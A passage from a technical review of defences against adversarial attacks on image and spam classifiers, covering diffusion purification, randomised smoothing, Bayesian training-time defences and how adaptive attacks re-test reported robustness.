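The best guess is the first original, so a purifier returns it and the classifier outputs A, but averaging over all three originals gives B a probability of 60%. Purifying also hides the uncertainty, because the classifier receives a clean-looking image of class A and may well assign A a probability of 99%. This is a problem for any decision that depends on the actual probability, such as whether to block a message when blocking legitimate mail is ten times as bad as missing spam.

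A single guess at the clean original does no harm if every plausible original has the same label, which is probably common for small changes to clear photographs. Making only one guess also saves a lot of work.

### TARO's several noise levels

TARO replaces DiffPure's single pass through noise with a repeated search. A lightly noised image keeps its details when the denoiser cleans it, but possibly also parts of the attack. A heavily noised one loses more of the attack, but also details that identify its class. TARO therefore denoises the image at both levels and combines the results. In the version with two levels, it starts from the received image and repeats four steps:

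1. Make two copies of the current image, one with a little noise and one with more.
2. Denoise both, which gives a fine estimate u_f and a coarse estimate u_c of the clean image.
3. Combine them into a target, u_c + γ (u_f − u_c).
4. Move the current image towards the target.

If a pixel's coarse estimate is 0.50, its fine estimate is 0.60 and γ is 1.4, the target is 0.64. The target lies beyond the fine estimate because a γ above 1 exaggerates the detail that the coarse estimate lost. Wesego and Rooshenas used a γ of 1.4 and 20 repetitions in most of their CIFAR-10 tests. The basic version leaves out the closeness term, so the result stays near the received image only because the search starts there and stops after a fixed number of steps.

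Using two levels helped TARO little against L∞ attacks. With γ set to 1, which removes the coarse estimate from the target, robust accuracy was 85.9%. The best setting in that comparison, 1.5, gave 87.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. At 3, robust accuracy fell to 55.8%. Against L2 attacks, the best setting was 2. At 1.5, an extra penalty for disagreement between the two estimates raised robust accuracy against L2 attacks from 69.3% to 89.1%, but the penalty made little difference against L∞ attacks. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect would have trouble choosing these settings.

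### Putting the attacker back

A year earlier, Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, had criticised other purifiers for treating an attack as generic corruption. Their method, AAOpt, keeps a diffusion model as the measure of plausibility but replaces the simple closeness term with a learned one:

−log p(x) − λ log p_pert(x − x')

A second network learns p_pert from generated attacks, so the formula gives a candidate original a low score if its difference from the received image looks like a typical attack pattern. p_pert is a learned version of p(x'|x), but it is still simpler than the attacker models used for spam, because it depends only on the difference, so a given pattern is equally likely on every image.

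AAOpt therefore needs more than clean data to train its purifier. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge in their later paper that this makes a defence depend on the attacks used to train it, and they present TARO as working with or without the learned term.

The table gives their main results on CIFAR-10. Every purifier protects the same classifier, which without a purifier was 94.8% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. The first two attacks take 20 gradient steps and average over the purifier's randomness. The last is a version of AutoAttack that follows the gradient through every step of the purification. All figures are percentages.

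| Defence | Clean | L∞ 8/255, gradient attack | L2 0.5, gradient attack | AutoAttack, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.4 | 51.3 | 82.1 | not given |
| AAOpt | 91.5 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| TARO | 93.4 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| TARO with the learned attacker term | 92.6 | 86.9 | 88.2 | 87.5 |

To save computation, the gradient attacks approximated the purifier's gradient in a single step. This probably overstates the robustness of basic TARO, which fell from 88% to 71% under the fuller attack. That is still close to the 73.7% of the leading adversarially trained model without its add-on, although TARO's classifier was never trained on attacked inputs. With the learned attacker term, TARO did much better than either. But the figures in the last column come from only 128 images, so each could easily be off by several points. Reported robustness for purifiers has also often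 collapsed later. When Wesego and Rooshenas re-tested a rival called CLIPure, its 91% fell to zero.

The learned term didn't help everywhere. On Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, it lowered TARO's robust accuracy from 72.3% to 67.3% at the same L∞ budget. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 66.7% to 70.7% under an attack that approximates the purifier's gradient. With or without the learned term, purification lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.6% to about 73%, so cleaning lowers accuracy more when the classes are harder to tell apart.

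Wesego and Rooshenas also tested a larger classifier on images with five kinds of ordinary damage, including snow and heavy compression. TARO raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 89.1%. The version with the attacker term reached only 87.4%, since there was no attack for it to model.

They report that running five steps on 128 small images took 1.38 seconds. Their main CIFAR-10 tests used 20 steps and 20 random repetitions, which would take almost a second per image if the time grows in proportion.

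### Smoothing as origin inference with a flat prior

Randomised smoothing makes the opposite simplification. It considers many possible originals instead of one, but uses no knowledge of what clean images look like. Arce and colleagues derive it from their general rule for origin inference by making three assumptions:

- The defender uses a single set of model parameters.
- Every possible image is equally likely to be the original, so p(x) is constant. This is a flat prior.
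- The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.

With a constant p(x), Bayes' rule leaves only the attacker model:

p(x|x') ∝ exp(−‖x' − x‖² / (2σ²))

The formula is symmetric in x and x', so it describes possible originals scattered around the received image just as it describes received images scattered around the original. The defender can therefore sample a possible original by adding Gaussian noise to the received image x'. Averaging the classifier's outputs over many such samples gives a smoothed classifier. If the classifier outputs a single label for each sample, the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

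Smoothing comes with a guarantee against every attacker within a certain distance, which no purifier described so far has, even though its assumptions are unrealistic. The flat prior is a poor model of clean images because it makes static as likely as a photograph. The attacker model is hardly better, because real attackers choose their changes carefully.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in its standard form. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common one. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within an L2 distance of

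R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could change 100 values by about 16/255 each, or 1,000 values by about 5/255 each, and stay within R.

The proof uses the worst-case classifier that fits the observed votes. Suppose 90% of noisy copies of an image get label A and 10% get label B. When an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. The classifier that would lose the most A votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with its B region on the far side, where the shifted cloud gains most.

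Ten per cent of the original cloud lies beyond a boundary 0.64 from its centre, or 1.28 standard deviations. If the attacker shifts the image by 0.3 towards the boundary, the new centre is 0.34 from it, and A still gets 75% of the votes. A shift of 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote, so A stays ahead for any smaller shift.

The radius is calculated for the worst case over all classifiers and all directions, so it holds regardless of how much the attacker knows or how the attack works. The attacker's change doesn't have to be Gaussian noise either, because the defender adds the Gaussian noise and knows its distribution exactly. Cohen and colleagues also show that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

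The guarantee is that the smoothed classifier will give the attacked input the same label as the clean original, even if that label is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size.

The defender also has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image with 100 copies, but the vote was then too close to give a label for 12% of images. An attacker could force such close votes.

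*LipNeXt* (2026) calls even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable where security is critical. This seems too strict for most uses, because the error comes from the defender's random sampling and is far smaller than the rate of ordinary mistakes. The computation required for thousands of copies per image is a more serious objection.

### Noise in training and recent certificates

The proof applies to any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier can recognise noisy images. Clean photographs don't contain this much noise, so smoothing usually requires training on noisy examples as well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for an earlier smoothing method on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5 in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. The method certified 12.8% of images without noise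 in training, barely better than guessing among ten classes, and 60.4% with it.

Smoothing therefore often combines training-time and operation-time defence. A developer can avoid retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it to clean each noisy copy before the vote. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser and the classifier together as one classifier. This method, called denoised smoothing, combines what the purifier has learned about clean images with the vote over many possible originals.

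More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the best model for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For the best model at a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this trade-off by choosing the noise level for each image separately. An attacker could try to manipulate that choice, so the method also smooths the network that makes it. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the noise level can't change and the radius within which the label can't change. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than with earlier methods that adapt the noise, by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at 0.75. On ImageNet, the relative gain was 17.1% at a radius of 1. Predictions took about 60% more computation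 than with standard smoothing.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports much larger gains. With uniform instead of Gaussian noise, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.1% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Certification is also almost ten times faster. However, the method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image. Deep networks aren't linear, so these certificates, unlike those of Cohen and colleagues, seem to depend on how accurate this approximation is.

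Certified radii are still small compared with the perturbation budgets researchers use to test purifiers. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74. To certify that distance with σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to give more than 99.97% of the noisy copies the same label. For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image and a budget of 4/255, the L2 size is 6.1, about twice the largest radius Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet.

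## Using the same attacker model in training or in operation

A training-time defence and an operation-time defence can both use the same attacker model, p(x'|x). Most comparisons between them also change the assumptions about the attacker, so they can't show whether the timing itself matters.

The two-word spam filter can use the same simulated attacks in training or in operation. Rejection sampling produced 10,000 simulated runs, of which 2,588 ended as a message with both words, and 88% of those were spam. A defender can store the runs and look up the matching ones when such a message arrives. The defender can also train a filter beforehand on all 10,000 attacked messages and their labels. A filter that counts how often each form of message is spam will learn a spam rate of 88% for messages with both words and 75% for those with only "prize", the same figures ACRA computes when a message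 arrives.

If the filter is flexible enough and trained on enough simulated attacks, using a fixed attacker model in training gives the same answer as using it in operation. A less flexible filter, such as naive Bayes, does worse. Trained on the same attacked mail, it learns that "meeting" now occurs in 58% of spam, but it can't learn that spammers add the word only to messages with "prize". It therefore gives a message with only "meeting" a 15% chance of being spam, when the correct figure is 1.5%. Origin inference avoids this mistake because it uses naive Bayes only for clean mail, where the words are independent, and handles the attack separately.

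The example also assumes that spammers behave the same way whatever the filter has learned. If they tailor their changes to the filter, the attacker model becomes p(x'|x, θ), and a filter trained on attacked mail will face different attacks than a filter trained on clean mail.

### Simulating an attack instead of inverting it

Gallego and colleagues moved their defense from operation to training because simulating an attack is much easier than inverting it for every incoming input, which was infeasible for images. The training-time method only requires a classifier, such as logistic regression or a neural network, that outputs probabilities and can be trained with gradient methods.

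Gallego Alcalá describes how to simulate attacks on images for this purpose. Ordinary adversarial training uses one damaging image for each training example, as if the defender knew exactly what the attacker would do. The thesis adds random noise to each step of the attack:

x_{t+1} = x_t − ε × sign(gradient of log p(y|x_t, θ)) + noise with variance 2ε

Each step uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to make the correct label y less probable. The defender can also pick the step size ε and the number of steps at random, or choose randomly between different attacks. This produces a range of plausible attacks on each image.

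With a step of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise in this formula has a standard deviation of 0.14, or 14 times the step. Taken literally, the method would then train the network more on noisy images than on attacked ones. The formula comes from Langevin dynamics, a sampling method in which noise of this size is correct if each step follows the gradient itself. Here each step uses only the gradient's sign, so the usual guarantee about what the method samples no longer holds. The simulation is therefore better understood as a practical way to vary the attacks than as an exact sample from a stated attacker model.

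Gallego Alcalá also allows for an attacker who doesn't know the defender's parameters. Training uses equal numbers of clean and attacked examples, and again adds noise to the gradient steps to produce several sets of parameters. The defence then averages the predictions of all the sets.

In the tests on UCI spam emails, the attacker adds words and has no gradient to follow. The thesis used only this second kind of uncertainty for these tests, with five sets of parameters. Logistic regression and a small neural network originally classified 93% to 94% of clean emails correctly. After robust training, their accuracy on attacked emails was 95% and 96%.

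Gallego Alcalá attributes the improvement over clean accuracy to regularisation. That is possible, but the models may also have learned to recognise spam by the words that spammers add, much as ACRA does. Regularisation should improve accuracy on clean mail too, but the thesis doesn't report how the robustly trained models did on it.

The thesis also tested the method on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The network trained on noisy attacks was more accurate than an adversarially trained one under both single-step and multi-step attacks, and the difference grew as the attacks became stronger.

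### Making clean and attacked images equally probable

The 2020 version of the method, in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, was also meant to connect training with inferring the clean original. It trained the network on a four-term loss designed to give clean and attacked data nearly the same log-probability.

The difference between p(x) and p(x') matters because Bayes' rule gives p(x|x') as p(x'|x) × p(x) / p(x'). If p(x) and p(x') are nearly equal, they cancel, and p(x|x') is approximately p(x'|x). Inferring the clean input from the attacked one, which is difficult, would then be almost the same as simulating the attack, which is easy.

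The algebra is correct, but a small gap in the network doesn't establish the premise. In Bayes' rule, p(x) is how common x is among clean inputs, and p(x') is how often x' arrives, whether or not anyone has altered it. Both are properties of the mail or the images, so training can't change them, although it can change the probabilities that a network assigns.

The two-word filter shows how far off the approximation can be. Messages with only "prize" make up 33.4% of unaltered mail, and spammers turn 64% of them into messages with both words. As a result, 25.9% of arriving messages contain both words, and 82% of those started with only "prize". The approximation would give 64% instead of 82%. The error is much larger for a message that arrives with only "prize". It must have started that way, so p(x|x') is 1, but the approximation would give p(x'|x), which is 0.36 because spammers leave only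 36% of the messages that start with only "prize" unaltered.

The approximation fails most clearly when many originals lead to the same received input. If ten equally common originals always become x', p(x'|x) is 1 for each, but p(x|x') is only 0.1.

A near-zero gap between the probabilities a network gives to clean and attacked images may not be desirable. PixelDefend's model of clean photographs gave attacked ones much lower probabilities, but if a network gives both the same probability, its probabilities can't be used to tell them apart. The gap also doesn't measure accuracy, since a network that gave every image the same probability would have no gap.

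The thesis, a year later, describes training on simulated attacks without the four-term loss, which the method doesn't need. A model trained on attacked examples can learn p(y|x') directly, without first working out p(x|x'), as the filter that counts messages shows.

### Two accounts of where the label comes from

Arce and colleagues put defences during training and defences during operation into one framework, and both use the same attacker model, p(x'|x, θ). They describe each defence with a graphical model, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which.

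In the operation-time model, the clean original x determines both the label y and, through the attacker, the received input x'. The defender therefore has to infer x from x' and then predict y from x.

The training-time model is a single chain from the original input x to an attacked version x' to the label y. Each training example gets an imaginary, unobserved x', and the label depends on x' instead of x. This trains the model to predict the correct label directly from attacked inputs. The assumption is odd if taken literally, because adding a word to spam doesn't change whether it is spam.

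A Bayesian defender starts with a prior distribution p(θ) over the parameters and updates it with the training data. Under the training-time model, the result is what Arce and colleagues call the robust posterior:

p(θ|data) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ᵢ [ average over x' from p(x'|xᵢ, θ) of p(yᵢ|x', θ) ]

For each training example, the formula averages the probability of the correct label over the attacks that the defender considers possible. A set of parameters gets more weight if this average is high across the examples. The formula doesn't involve p(x), so the defender no longer needs to model clean inputs, the hardest part of origin inference for images.

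### What the training actually optimises

The robust posterior is too hard to compute for a neural network. Arce and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and adjusts that distribution to fit as well as possible. The quantity to maximise contains the logarithm of an average over attacks, which is awkward to estimate from a few simulations. They therefore maximise a lower bound that puts the logarithm inside the average:

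average of log p(yᵢ|x', θ) ≤ log of the average of p(yᵢ|x', θ)

Replacing the exact formula with the bound makes training easier, but also changes what the model learns. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 under one simulated attack and 0.1 under another. The exact formula takes the logarithm of the average probability, 0.5, which is −0.69. A second network that gives 0.5 under both attacks gets the same score. The bound averages the logarithms instead, which gives −1.20 for the first network and −0.69 for the second. Training with the bound therefore favors the second network, which does not fail badly under either attack.

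The exact formula and the bound also differ in how much weight they give each attack during training. In an appendix, Arce and colleagues show how to estimate the gradient of the exact formula, which weights each simulated attack by the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For the first network, the attack it already withstands gets 90% of the weight, and the one that fools it gets 10%. The bound weights both equally, while standard adversarial training would put all the weight on the attack that fools the network. Anyone who wants a robust model may well prefer the bound, even though it only approximates the formula.

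Arce and colleagues show that standard adversarial training is a limiting case of their framework. This case requires an attacker model that puts all its probability on the most damaging change within the budget, a flat prior, and a defender who keeps only the most probable set of parameters. Maximising the robust posterior is then the same as minimising the worst-case loss. The same steps lead to logit pairing if the prior instead penalises differences between the network's raw scores for x and x', although this isn't a prior in the usual sense because it depends on the training examples.

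The limiting case has a similar problem, because the most damaging change depends on the correct label, but the attacker model in the framework, p(x'|x, θ), doesn't include the label. For the linear classifier from the discussion of adversarial training, the worst attack on one input at ε = 0.2 reduces the probability of "yes" to 45% if "yes" is correct, and the probability of "no" to 27% if "no" is correct. These add up to 72%, but the probabilities of all possible labels for an input have to add up to 100%. The limit does give the formula for adversarial training, but the formula no longer belongs to a proper probability model. The simulated attackers in the experiments also used the correct label, so the same objection applies there.

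### An earlier Bayesian scheme

Arce and colleagues found a more basic inconsistency in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018). That work also tried to improve on adversarial training by replacing its single worst case with a probability distribution over attacks. Its algorithm alternates between two random draws, where L is the loss on the attacked dataset:

- The learner draws parameters with probability proportional to e^(−L) × p(θ), which favours a low loss.
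- The attacker draws an attacked dataset with probability proportional to e^(L − α × cost), which favours a high loss but avoids costly changes.

Alternating draws like these, called Gibbs sampling, normally produce samples from a joint distribution over parameters and attacked datasets. This works only if both rules are conditional distributions of the same joint distribution.

Suppose such a joint distribution exists. To match the learner's rule, it must have the form e^(−L) × p(θ) × g, where g depends on the datasets but not on θ. Matching the attacker's rule as well would require g to be proportional to e^(2L − α × cost). But L depends on θ, so g would too, which is a contradiction. The only exception is a loss that splits into one part that depends only on the parameters and another that depends only on the data, and no useful loss has this form.

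The algorithm might still produce robust networks, and Arce and colleagues don't dispute that. But its results aren't samples from a posterior, so a defender can't rely on the probabilities as a Bayesian measure of uncertainty about the attacker.

### An example where the answers differ

Arce and colleagues also prove that their two strategies generally give different predictions. Their proof uses a model simple enough to solve with algebra. The clean original x is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. The attacker rescales it and adds normal noise to get x'. The quantity to predict, y, is θ times x plus additional normal noise.

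The two strategies can agree only if their predictions have the same variance at every attacked input x'. This would require a quantity that grows with the square of x' to equal a constant, which is possible only if x' reveals the original input x exactly. The strategies therefore give different predictions whenever the attack leaves any doubt about x.

The numbers in the following example are not from the paper, which gives only the algebra. Suppose every variance is 1, the true slope θ is 2, and the attacker adds noise without rescaling. The defender has unlimited clean data and knows all the variances, and the received input is x' = 2.

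With origin inference, the defender learns the correct slope of 2 from the clean data. Clean inputs and the attacker's noise have equal variance, so the best estimate of x is 1, halfway between 0 and 2, with a variance of 0.5. The prediction for y has a mean of 2 × 1 = 2. Its variance is 3, the sum of 1 from the ordinary noise and 2² × 0.5 = 2 from the uncertainty about x.

The exact robust posterior treats each clean y as if it came from an unseen noisy version of x. With a slope of θ, it expects the data to scatter around the line with a variance of 1 + θ², which would be 5 for a slope of 2. The actual variance is only 1. A smaller slope fits the scatter better but the line worse, and the best compromise is the value of θ that minimises

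log(1 + θ²) + (1 + (2 − θ)²) / (1 + θ²)

This is about 1.34. The model multiplies the received 2 by this slope and predicts 2.69, with a variance of 1.

Training with the bound amounts to training on simulated attacked inputs, so it finds the slope θ that best predicts y from x + noise. This slope minimises (2 − θ)² + θ², which gives θ = 1.

| Method | Learned slope | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
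|---|---|---|---|
| Origin inference | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Exact robust posterior | 1.34 | 2.69 | 1 |
| Optimised bound | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the attacker model is right, the values of y that go with x' = 2 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, so origin inference is correct. The exact training-time answer has the wrong mean and is too confident. The bound has the right mean but is also too confident. Its 95% interval would contain the true y only 74% of the time, and the interval from the exact robust posterior only 71%.

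The bound is overconfident only because the example fixes the noise variance at 1. If training also estimated the variance, the estimate would settle on 3 and the bound would agree with origin inference. The same is true of the filter that counts messages. A flexible model trained on enough simulated attacks learns the distribution of y given x', which is what origin inference calculates.

The proof therefore holds for the two graphical models, but it doesn't show that timing matters in itself. The exact robust posterior is inaccurate because it wrongly assumes that the clean training labels came from attacked inputs. The approximation that Arce and colleagues introduced for convenience removes most of the error in this example.

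### The digit experiments

Arce and colleagues compared their defences on MNIST with a small Bayesian neural network. They trained several versions:

- **Noisy one-step training** uses one gradient step plus Gaussian noise on half of the examples and leaves the other half clean.
- **Mixed-attack training** draws from four kinds of change. It only adds Gaussian noise 40% of the time, and otherwise takes one gradient step towards one of three different goals, each 20% of the time.
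- **Learned-attacker training** uses a second network that learns to produce damaging changes while the classifier learns to resist them. Half of the examples are clean.
- **Adversarial training**, the comparison method, uses one-step attacks without noise on half of the examples.

They also tested the offline and online forms of origin inference, both of which reweight stored training images. Each prediction used five sets of parameters and 100 randomly chosen training images. The table gives results without an attack and under a fifty-step gradient attack with an L2 budget of 2. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label, so lower is better. A model that always gave each digit a probability of 10% would score 2.30.

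| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Clean log loss | Log loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step training | 96 | 67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixed-attack training | 97 | 70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned-attacker training | 96 | 60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Offline origin inference | 87 | 77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |
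| Online origin inference | 89 | 81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

Online origin inference was the most accurate method under attack, 11 points ahead of mixed-attack training, but it was 8 points less accurate than mixed-attack training on clean digits. On these figures, it makes fewer mistakes overall than mixed-attack training only if more than about 42% of the images are attacked.

Its probabilities are much worse than its accuracy suggests. Even without an attack, its log loss is higher than if it gave every digit equal probability. If nearly all the loss comes from the 11% of digits it gets wrong, the average loss on those is about 31, meaning it gives the correct label a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴. The log loss suggests that the nearest stored image often gets nearly all the weight, and with only 100 stored images, the nearest one will sometimes show a different digit. Arce and colleagues attribute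 the lower clean accuracy to oversmoothing, but that should make predictions underconfident.

Mixed-attack training also has a log loss above 2.30 under attack, so its probabilities aren't reliable there either. But it does far better on clean digits, where its log loss of 0.22 is close to the undefended network's 0.12.

Arce and colleagues also tested how reliable the models' uncertainty estimates were. They mixed digits with small pictures of clothing and kept the half of the images about which each model was most certain. The attacker tried to make the models uncertain about digits and certain about clothing. Mixed-attack and learned-attacker training did better than origin inference at every attack strength, which is consistent with the log losses.

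The share of clean examples in training mattered. When every training example was attacked, clean accuracy fell from 96% to 84% with noisy one-step training and from 96% to 59% with the learned attacker. Training a network only on attacked digits amounts to assuming that every digit it receives will be attacked. The share of clean examples is therefore part of the attacker model, and an operation-time defence would have to include the same assumption explicitly.

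### Wine ratings and energy use

Arce and colleagues ran the same comparison on two problems with numerical answers, rating wines and predicting the energy needs of buildings. The table gives the root mean square error without an attack and under the most damaging of four attacks.

| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, worst attack | Energy, clean | Energy, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 9.73 |
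| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 |
| Mixed-attack training | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 |
| Learned-attacker training | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 |
| Offline origin inference | 1.13 | 1.15 | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Online origin inference | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 |

On the wine data, learned-attacker training did better than origin inference both with and without an attack. The error of online origin inference stayed between 1.07 and 1.11 under all four attacks, compared with 1.11 on clean data. This stability isn't much of an achievement, because a model that always predicted the average rating would be just as stable.

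The energy results are more favourable to origin inference. Its error rose only slightly under attack and, in the worst case, was about a third lower than that of mixed-attack training. The clean errors of the training-time defences varied a lot between the three test sets, so their lead on clean data is uncertain. Origin inference again gave poor probabilities. Under the attack that gave all three defences their highest log loss, online origin inference had a log loss of 7.97, compared with 6.78 for mixed-attack training and 5.59 for learned-attacker training. The offline version had a log loss of 39.66.

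On these small problems, online origin inference also took only about five times as long as an ordinary prediction, compared with about 1,500 times on MNIST. Mixed-attack training took about twice as long as ordinary training on MNIST.

### A weak version of adversarial training

Arce and colleagues conclude that modelling uncertainty about the attacker improves on adversarial training. Their strongest evidence is that noisy one-step training reached 67% under the fifty-step attack, while adversarial training, which also used one-step attacks on half of the examples, reached 14%.

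However, 14% is a very low score for adversarial training on MNIST. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a network against multi-step attacks with the same L2 budget of 2. It classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 69.2% under attack. They tested it with several kinds of L2 attack, most with ten random restarts, and counted a digit as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. Their network was larger and not Bayesian, so the two experiments don't match exactly. Still, standard adversarial training scored about the same as the 70% reported for mixed-attack training, against a broader set of attacks and with better clean accuracy.

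Training against a one-step attack probably explains part of the result, since Mądry and colleagues had already found that such training can leave a network with no protection from multi-step attacks. But networks that fail in this way usually do well against the one-step attack itself. The adversarially trained network in this comparison classified only 44% of digits correctly under a one-step attack, while the noisy version reached 81%. The first network seems to have been trained badly even for the kind of attack it had seen. Noise therefore improved this particular training procedure, but the comparison doesn't show that a probabilistic attacker model beats adversarial training done well.

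All four attacks that Arce and colleagues used also follow gradients. Maini and colleagues found that many of the networks they trained against several kinds of attack withstood gradient attacks but failed against attacks that use only the network's answers. The scores of the training-time defences could therefore be too high as well.

MNIST is a limited test, though perhaps a better one than its reputation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) explains that a defence can resist many L∞ attacks on MNIST by turning every pixel black or white, but argues against abandoning the dataset. Such tricks help less against the L2 attacks used here. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, a network trained against L∞ attacks withstood 90.3% of those but only 13.6% of L2 attacks.

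### What the attacks were aimed at

The defence puts a reweighting step in front of a network trained on clean digits. The 81% figure for online origin inference depends on whether the attack targeted the network alone or the two together. Arce and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box but don't say whether they computed the gradient through the reweighting step.

The results suggest that both attacks targeted the undefended network rather than the reweighting. Going from one gradient step to fifty reduced the accuracy of mixed-attack training from 86% to 70%, but that of online origin inference only from 83% to 81%. The stronger attack should have done more damage if it had targeted the reweighting. The small drop is to be expected if the extra steps improved an attack on a different model.

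In that case, the comparison is unequal, because the training-time defences faced attacks on the model that made the predictions, while origin inference faced attacks on only one of its parts. Arce and colleagues also don't say which attacker model their operation-time defences used, so the experiment may not have kept the attacker model the same.

A direct attack was possible. With a Gaussian attacker model, the weights change smoothly with the received image, so an attacker can compute how each pixel affects them. At 2.47 seconds per prediction, a fifty-step attack would take a little over two minutes per image, plus the time to compute the gradients. This is slow but feasible for a few hundred digits.

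## Whether operation-time defences survive an attacker who knows them

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, so testing with a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) protected an ImageNet classifier with CRDR, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. The classifier got 36.1% of the images right under a ten-step gradient attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Increasing only the number of steps lowered this to 23.3% at 50 steps and 19.2% at 400.

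Testers therefore want an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a fixed network, an attack that follows the gradient is usually adaptive enough. With an operation-time defence, the attacker has to find a change that still causes a mistake after the defence has processed the image, and the gradient of the whole process is often hard to compute.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

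Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10. Changing a pixel from 101 to 102 does not change the result, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack cannot use it to choose how to change the pixel. The classifier is still vulnerable, because a change from 104 to 106 moves the rounded value from 100 to 110.

The usual remedy comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper that broke PixelDefend. The tester runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned the image unchanged. This works well if the defence changes images only slightly. If it changes them more, the tester can train a differentiable network to imitate the defence and use that network's gradient.

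A purifier that adds fresh random noise gives a different gradient on every run, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs. Averaging over 100 runs cuts the random error to a tenth, but each step of the attack then takes 100 times as much computation.

Calculating an exact gradient through many steps normally requires storing every intermediate result, which can take more memory than the computer has. Testers get around this by storing a few intermediate images and recomputing the rest. The gradient may also shrink to almost nothing, or grow without limit, as it passes through the steps.

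Some results show that a test has gone wrong. Croce and colleagues mention two: a one-step attack that does more damage than a multi-step one, and an attack designed around the defence that does less damage than one that ignores it. Räber and colleagues used another sign, accuracy that stays high under a very large attack budget. With a compression model called Hyperprior, accuracy was 79.2% on clean images and 77.8% after a 400-step attack with a budget of 16/255. The same attack reduced accuracy to under 2% with every other compressor in the test. They then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and got almost the same result, so the real gradient had not helped the attack. When they used the gradient of an imitation network instead, accuracy under attack with a budget of 4/255 fell from 78.8% to 1.0%.

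### Nine defences re-tested

Croce and colleagues applied these techniques to the nine operation-time defences they had timed. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The fourth column gives the robust accuracy of the underlying model without the operation-time defence, and the last gives classification time relative to that model.

| What the defence does | Reported | Re-measured | Underlying model | Time |
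|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the image's features through a stabilising layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes at once | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Changes the image until a detector rates it as clean | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Changes the image to restore structure that attacks disturb | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the classifier's first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
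| Repairs the image with a network that also helped to train the classifier | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Corrects the network's internal values (budget 2/255) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Changes the image until altered copies of it get the same answer | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a learned denoiser | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

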